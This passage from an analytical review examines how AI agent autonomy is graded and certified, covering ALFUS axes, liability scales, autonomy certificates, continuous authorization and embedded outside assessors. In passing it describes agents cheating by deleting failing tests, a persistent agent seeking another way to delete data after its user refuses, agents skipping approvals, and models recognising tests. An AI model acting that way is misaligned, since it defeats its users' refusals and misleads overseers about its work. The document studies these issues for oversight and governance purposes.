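A profile can also stay the same when an agent's permissions change. California's freeway ban would not change any of the Waymo car's four scores, because Level 4 autonomy means that the car drives alone "in certain circumstances" and the score doesn't specify which ones. By contrast, giving a model new tools or a longer memory can change several scores at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, and ask when a modified agent becomes a different agent.

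The *Nature* version of August 2026 moves the profiles into the title, and its abstract in The Living Library presents them as guidance for effective governance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were more cautious in the 2025 abstract, where they described the framework as an opportunity to develop governance approaches. Using the profiles as guidance requires more consistent scores, because a regulator can rely on a profile only if different evaluators would produce roughly the same one. In the 2025 version, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledged that choosing and validating a measure for each dimension was still a significant undertaking.

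### Four agents on one ladder and three axes

Four examples show what a single grade leaves out. In the first, a calculator agent does sums in the background of an application. In the second, a coding agent repairs faults in a sandbox, a sealed copy of a company's system that the company can reset. The third example has the same agent making the same repairs with write access to the production database, which holds the live records. It needs no approval in either place. In the fourth, a shopping agent searches the open web for a particular printer cartridge and fills a basket, but needs its user's approval to pay.

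The ladder in the table is Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. The axis scores are rough judgements on the 0-to-3 scale from the ALFUS appendix.

| Agent | User-role level | Task | Environment | Independence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator agent | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Coding agent in production | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Shopping agent | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

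In the sandbox, little changes unless the agent changes it, and the agent can retry after a mistake. In production, customers keep placing orders while the agent works, and a bad edit may spoil the records the agent needs for the next step. The shopping agent has the most difficult environment because prices and stock change and a web page may contain hostile text. The shopping agent scores lower for independence because a person makes one of the decisions.

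The ladder puts three of the four agents, the calculator agent and both versions of the coding agent, at level 5, so it does not distinguish between them. It places the shopping agent below the calculator agent, which correctly describes who approves what but would mislead anyone who uses the level to decide which agent to watch. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale would not help much, because the coding agent would have the same grade in both places and the calculator agent's grade would be as ambiguous as the washing machine's.

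The three axes separate all six pairs. But the sandboxed coding agent and the shopping agent both get 6 if the evaluator adds the scores, and both get 1 if the evaluator takes the minimum. The coding agent does harder work in an easy environment without supervision, while the shopping agent does easier work in a hard environment with some supervision.

The coding agent gets the highest total when it works in production. The ALFUS group would have seen a high total as a good result, because it meant that a system could do more, but a regulator might see the same total as a warning. The agent is identical in both settings, so the extra point doesn't mean that it has improved, and the point alone doesn't measure danger.

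The two versions of the coding agent differ by only one point, on the difficulty axis. If the company copied live orders into the sandbox as they arrived and allowed the agent only one attempt, the sandbox would be as difficult as production. The two rows of the table would then be the same, even though a mistake would be harmless in the sandbox and could destroy the company's records in production.

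Efficacy captures this difference better. An agent that can make substantial and lasting changes has an efficacy of 2 in the simulated sandbox and, if the evaluator treats a live database like a physical environment, 4 in production. A useful profile for these agents therefore needs a score for consequences as well as the three ALFUS axes.

### The case for a single scale

The most developed argument for one scale comes from liability law. Smakman, Soder and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy*, a workshop paper from 2024, proposed a scale to structure discussions of who is liable when an agent causes harm. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, expanded it into a policy brief for the European think tank interface. They draw on two British laws about self-driving vehicles:

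- Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer promptly compensates the victim of an accident that a car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.
- Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat isn't liable for offences such as speeding while the car drives itself. The company responsible for the self-driving system is. The person still has other duties, such as making sure that the car is insured.

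Soder and colleagues propose five levels of agent autonomy and conclude that liability should move from the user to the developer as the user loses control. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under substantial supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and more of the liability falls on the developer. They expect such a scale to clarify what counts as reasonable care and to encourage developers to build approval steps, activity logs and emergency overrides.

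A single scale has an advantage in settling liability. A victim needs to know whom to sue, and an insurer needs to know whose conduct to examine. Four separate scores are of little use to either unless someone explains how they affect who is responsible. A shared scale also gives courts and developers the same vocabulary before the first cases are brought.

But each level of the scale that Soder and colleagues propose combines three things: how general the agent's functions are, who controls when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments. The shopping agent has a narrow function, shared control and access to the whole web, so it could belong at several levels.

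Combining the dimensions into one grade can also shift liability to the wrong party. Suppose a company takes the coding agent out of its sandbox and connects it to the production database. The added access could raise the agent's level and move liability towards the developer, even though the company chose to connect it. If liability should follow control, a scale that measured only control would be a better basis for assigning it. The British rule on driving offences depends on something close to a yes-or-no fact, whether the car was driving itself at the time.

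The exact boundary between levels can affect who is liable, as level 3 shows. In the summary of their brief, Soder and colleagues say that responsibility begins to move to developers at levels 3 and 4. In the body, they expect users to be liable at levels 1 to 3 and less so at levels 4 and 5. They offer these as rules of thumb, so the difference isn't a serious flaw, but a user of a level 3 agent would want to know which version a court would adopt.

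Developers might also add approvals mainly to keep liability with the user, since an approval button lowers the agent's level even if the user clicks it without reading. A court could ask whether the user had a realistic chance to prevent the harm, but it would then rely on evidence about that user and that action instead of on the level.

*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* defends a single scale on different grounds. Its three levels describe only what an agent's design allows it to do to the arrangements that coordinate its work. Permissions can change quickly, so a scale based on design is more stable. The paper also makes the worst-case argument that nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will hold a capable agent below the level its design makes possible. The scale avoids the problem of weighting dimensions because it has only one. It would not distinguish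 a closely restricted agent from an unrestricted one with the same design, so a company would still need a separate record of what it permits each agent to do.

A single scale of autonomy levels may also need to be supplemented. The 2025 AI Agent Index, for example, recorded approval rules separately from levels. A reader who learns that ChatGPT Agent is at levels 2 to 4 still needs those rules to know which actions require permission.

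The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, criticised levels of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), long before these agents existed. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), a briefing for the defence industry, summarises the board's preferred alternative as a framework with three facets, one of which is the "cognitive echelon", or scope of control. The board still thought that the department was underusing autonomy and should adopt it more aggressively, according to *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists.

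The board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". Under this definition, a single level describes a whole machine poorly, because a drone might hold its altitude by itself while a person chooses its route. Similarly, the shopping agent searches alone but pays only with permission. Using three scores doesn't solve this problem if each score covers the whole job. An evaluator could instead score searching and paying separately, which would show that the agent has full independence in searching and very little in paying.

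### What the three axes leave out

None of the ALFUS axes measures whether an agent does its work honestly. If an evaluator gave two agents the same tasks in the same environments, with the same rules for human involvement, they could get the same scores even if one cheated in 1% of its runs and the other in 60%.

The two agents could receive identical scores on all three axes, so a company choosing by those scores would have no reason to prefer either. The difference between them would come from their design and training, or from the software around them, none of which the axes describe.

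Cheating can also distort the other measurements. Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass and deletes the test instead of fixing the bug. Software that checks only whether tests fail would count this as a success. The agent might then appear to need no human help, and its achievable autonomy would look higher than it is. An evaluator measuring achievable autonomy therefore has to check for cheating before counting successes.

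*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes dimensions that come closer to describing an agent's own tendencies: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Only independent operation corresponds to an ALFUS axis. Goal persistence could matter a great deal for the database migration agent. If its user refuses permission to delete a table, an agent that gives up easily will stop, while a very persistent one with the same task, database and approval rule may look for another way to get rid of the data.

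The paper proposes measuring and controlling these properties through representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model. If this works reliably, an evaluator could detect a tendency before it appears in a test or causes harm. The paper suggests uses for the measurements including mandatory tests, limits for particular fields and insurance prices that rise with an agent's agency. An insurer would have to reduce the measurements to one price, but it could choose the weights from its claims records. A hospital or a court could use the same measurements differently.

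The three axes also omit how many people an agent serves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users greatly increases its efficacy. A shopping agent that picks the wrong cartridge once in a thousand purchases is a small nuisance to one household. If a hundred million people each use it once, it makes a hundred thousand wrong purchases, even though its task, environment and need for approval have not changed.

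## Certificates that state an agent's maximum autonomy

A single level is less misleading if it comes with a description of the agent and its environment. Feng and colleagues propose combining these in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that gives the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. A third party would issue the certificate to the agent's developer. It would be stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

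### How a developer would obtain a certificate

A certificate for the migration agent described earlier might allow level 4, where the user is an approver. It would cover one combination of model, prompts and database tools, working on one company's records. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives the third party a working agent in a private deployment for testing.
2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher.
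3. The third party runs its own private evaluations to check whether the agent meets the objectives in the autonomy case.
4. If the agent meets them, the third party issues a certificate for the claimed level. Otherwise it informs the developer and asks for a new version of the agent, the case or both.

The third party could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

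A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, because either can alter how the agent interacts with its user. A new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool would require renewal, as would a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where the user and the agent may find new tasks to divide between them. The developer renews the certificate by repeating the whole procedure, though the third party could work faster if it approved the previous case and the update is minor. Feng and colleagues don't define a minor update. The size of the edit would be a poor guide, since cutting one line from a prompt can remove the instruction to ask before deleting anything.

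Feng and colleagues compare the autonomy case to a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given context. Both set objectives, argue that the system meets them, supply evidence and define the scope of the argument. But an autonomy case concludes only that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy, not that it is safe. The migration agent could have a strong autonomy case for level 4 and still be unsafe because the person approving its requests doesn't understand them, while an agent in a sealed sandbox could be safe at level 5.

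A developer could prepare the two cases together and use one to support the other. For example, evidence that a level 3 agent consults its user before acting could help show that it is safe in some high-stakes work. The developer would also need evidence that the user's advice prevents mistakes.

### The claimed uses

Certificates could help developers decide what to test. Feng and colleagues suggest testing long-term planning more rigorously in agents certified at level 4 or 5, because those agents plan without their users. For agents at levels 2 and 3, developers might concentrate on the components that control when and how the agent asks for feedback.

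A developer could also use certificates to choose agents that work well together. A system of only level 1 agents would stall because each would wait for someone to assign it a task. Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer, debug or audit the system. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many level 2 agents, to be more useful. They report no experiment on this, but Trumpler and colleagues' supply-chain game offers some support, since the effect of autonomy depended on a company's place in the chain.

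Someone combining agents would also need to know who or what approves each agent's actions. The user can be another program, so a level 4 agent could comply with its certificate even if a level 5 agent approved all its actions and no person saw any of them.

Certificates could also inform the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as generating its own revenue, as a sign that an agent is risky. If a level 5 agent succeeds at this task and a level 4 agent fails, a framework that counts only unaided success may rate the level 4 agent as safer. But if the level 4 agent would need only one simple approval from a user to earn the money, the two agents would pose similar risks.

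The approver determines how similar the risks are. A fraudster would approve immediately, so the approval step offers no protection against deliberate misuse. It offers more protection if the agent tries to raise money against its user's wishes, because the user can refuse. A regulator who compared only the levels on the two agents' certificates could repeat the mistake in the safety framework. To avoid it, an evaluator has to find out what the level 4 agent can do once someone approves.

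### A level with some of its context

The certificate resembles ALFUS's contextual autonomous capability because both tie a level of independence to a particular context. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability and environment, but their certificate is valid only for one combination of the agent's specifications and environment. These positions are consistent because evidence about how one version of an agent treats its user may not apply to another version or setting.

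A certificate would still provide less context than an ALFUS grade. It lists the agent's parts instead of its missions, and a buyer can't tell from a list of models, prompts and tools whether the agent can repair an invoicing fault. It also names the environment without grading its difficulty. A company would have to judge whether its website is close enough to the one in the certificate.

If every difference counted as a new environment, an agent that shops on the open web could never keep a certificate, because the web changes daily. The certifier would have to define the environment as a range of conditions, such as public shopping sites whose prices may change during a visit, and test the agent across that range. ALFUS's unfinished scales for change and interference were meant to describe such ranges.

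### Proving that an agent stays below a level

Assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to succeed. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers use it to choose which autonomy level to claim, and that third parties use it to check the claim. However, an autonomy case has to show that the agent won't act with less human involvement than its level requires.

Suppose a research agent asks its user for advice but guesses if nobody replies within a minute. It reaches the required success rate only with advice, so assisted evaluation puts it at level 3. But if its user leaves it running overnight, it makes every decision itself, as a level 5 agent would, and makes many of them badly. A level 3 certificate would be wrong even though the evaluator followed the procedure. To find this out, the certifier would have to test what the agent does when its user is absent, refuses a request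 or gives a vague answer.

No number of tests can prove that an agent will never skip an approval. If the chance of a skip is $p$ each time, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest skip rate that the tests leave reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent skips no approvals in 300 tests, the certifier can be 95% confident only that its skip rate is below about 1%. An agent that makes 2,000 deletions a month could still skip about 20 approvals in that time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a skip.

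The agent may also behave differently in real use than in testing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limitations of testing only the finished model. Testing a private copy of an agent has the same limitation.

A certifier can avoid much of the difficulty when software outside the model enforces the limit. If a database rejects any deletion that lacks a person's signature, the certifier can inspect that control and try to get around it. The result then depends less on the model's judgement. Certificates would be most reliable for level 4 agents with a fixed list of actions that need approval, and least reliable for level 3 agents, which have to recognise for themselves when they need advice.

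### Updates and user settings

Developers may change an agent's prompts every week. If a review takes two weeks, the agent would never have a valid certificate unless the certifier approved most changes in advance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes systems that refine their own prompts, skills and memory while they work, so an agent could also invalidate its certificate without any action by its developer.

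Shajari argues that fixed permissions suit such agents poorly and proposes adjusting them continuously. The person or organisation responsible for an agent sets a ceiling on what it may do. Below that ceiling, software determines how much authority current evidence justifies. It counts only evidence that is still valid and applies to present conditions. When the evidence no longer supports a permission, the software reduces the agent's authority, and it can restore that authority when new evidence arrives. Autonomy is one of several separate limits, along with resources, delegation and approvals.

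An agent's authority can therefore shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a company has evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption makes those assumptions false, so the software lowers the agent's position limits, requires human approval or allows only recommendations. It also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and a new limit creates version 42 before the order goes out, a checkpoint rejects the order and the agent has to request authorisation again.

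An autonomy certificate could set the agent's maximum autonomy in such a system, so a slow review would be less of a problem. The approach works only if someone has recorded which evidence supports which permission. Shajari tested it only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker, and does not claim that it is guaranteed to prevent harmful behaviour in other fields.

User settings cause a different problem because they can raise an agent's autonomy. If the user of a level 4 agent can choose which actions require approval and lists none, the agent is close to level 5, even though its model, prompts and tools haven't changed. Products already offer similar choices, and experienced users of Claude Code often let it take all actions without their approval.

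Feng and colleagues don't explain how a certificate would handle an agent whose autonomy level depends on its settings. The certifier could assign the highest level that any setting permits, but many agents would then get level 5 even if most people use them cautiously. It could instead require the developer to lock certain approvals, or issue a certificate for each configuration and have the software report which one is active. Locked approvals are the easiest to check, but users with good reasons to skip them may choose a different agent. A lock also can't stop users from approving actions carelessly, so it limits permitted autonomy but not observed autonomy.

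### What the level leaves out

A level 5 certificate would prove very little. An autonomy case has to show that an agent operates at or below the claimed level, and level 5 is the highest, so any agent would qualify, including a harmful one.

In Feng and colleagues' procedure, the certifier checks only whether the agent matches the developer's claim, not whether the claimed level is too high for the environment. Yet they describe the certificate as prescribing the maximum level at which an agent can operate, which sounds like permission. The coding agent from the earlier comparison could have a level 5 certificate for its sandbox and another for the production database, and a buyer would find no warning in either that a mistake in production could destroy live records.

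Attaching a safety case to the certificate would fill part of this gap. The certifier could also refuse to certify high levels of autonomy where an error would be serious or irreversible, but it would then have to judge safety, which is a larger task than checking how an agent treats its user. A profile with a score for consequences would at least let the buyer see the difference.

### A rival certificate

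A proposal for companies in regulated industries puts the autonomy level alongside more of the information a buyer needs. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a "Trust Certificate" for one version of an agent. The certificate covers an "operational envelope" with five parts. Their example is an agent that checks bank customers for signs of money laundering:

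| Part of the envelope | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag suspicious activity, file reports and escalate cases, but not approve loans |
| Subject areas | Money laundering, customer identity and sanctions |
| Safety rules that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report |
| Regulations | The relevant US banking rules |
| Autonomy level | L2: act alone within limits and escalate when uncertain |

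The levels run from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards. A higher level requires more tests and a higher pass rate. The verdict can be approved, conditional or rejected. Because the permitted actions are explicit, two L2 agents can have very different certificates, and an L3 agent must still pass a demanding set of tests. This avoids the empty certificate at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale.

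Tuan and Sanyal generate the tests automatically from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules. In a pilot covering financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, they produced 1,800 test scenarios and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented types of user. The ontology scenarios' advantage over simpler prompting methods was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because they covered less than half of the requirements, an agent could pass every test and still break a rule that no test addressed.

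One of their cases also shows that a failure might have little to do with an agent's autonomy level. During a trial run at a Vietnamese bank, an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent would have made the same mistake at any level of independence. A person approving its results might have caught the mistake, but only by checking the names again.

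According to Tuan and Sanyal, standards already require software for aircraft, medical devices and cars to be verified before use, but there is no equivalent for agents in regulated industries. They describe the Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST began in February 2026, as covering identity, security and interoperability. These subjects do not include grading autonomy, which NIST did for unmanned systems in ALFUS. The work on identity could still help with certificates, because without a reliable identifier a dishonest developer could attach one agent's certificate to another. An identifier would show which agent holds a certificate, but not whether the agent stays within its certified level.

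Singapore's governance framework for agents bases the level of supervision on what could go wrong, which Tuan and Sanyal summarise as oversight in proportion to risk. Feng and colleagues' certificate is instead based on the developer's design, and others must decide whether the supervision is enough.

Feng and colleagues' levels are more widely used than their certificates, appearing in the TrustX framework, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and *Defining AI Agents*. Describing an agent with a level takes much less work than testing it against an autonomy case, and doesn't require a certifier.

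### What outside assessors examine

AI companies gave outside assessors much more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

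Governments have also started to require or encourage outside audits. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WCBU's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires annual independent audits of safety practices for frontier models, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says the requirement starts in 2028. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding".

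None of these arrangements sets out to grade an agent's autonomy:

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Developer |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether monitoring would detect it | Models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Models |
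| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Developer's tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Models |
| Illinois audits | Safety practices | Developer |
| Auditors under the White House accord | "Model safety" | Models, according to the stated aim |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to examining agents in their surroundings. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed the risk of misalignment from agents used inside those companies. It did not certify how independently each agent could work.

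A certifier would face the same problems of access and independence as these assessors. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they assess, but an evaluator without a financial stake may still have little control over what it can publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions.

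The newer access also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

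Critics wanted the assessors to have broader access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. An autonomy certifier might not need internal messages if it only had to check an approval button. But to judge whether an agent asks for help at the right moments, the certifier would need records of real use, which a developer may consider confidential.

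There may also be too few qualified certifiers. The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra makes a more basic objection to talk of auditing, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra argues that outsiders should first produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can check the evaluators' reasoning.

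An autonomy claim can be more precise than the claims Cotra criticises. A certifier can test the claim that an agent cannot delete a table without a person's approval, whereas the claim that it consults its user when it should is much closer to the kind that has no settled method of testing. Cotra's case for publishing evidence applies to both. If the certifier published the autonomy case and its test results along with the level, a buyer could see whether the agent had passed 30 tests or 30,000.

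Regulators of particular products already issue permissions that are closer to an autonomy certificate than anything the AI companies' assessors issue. The rules of Utah's acne pilot and California's permits for Waymo both specify how independently a named system may work and under what conditions. These permissions cover the task and the consequences of mistakes because regulators wrote them for one job. The lack of a common scale prevents comparisons between prescribing software and a driverless car, and similar permissions would be hard to write for an agent that accepts any task its user can describe.
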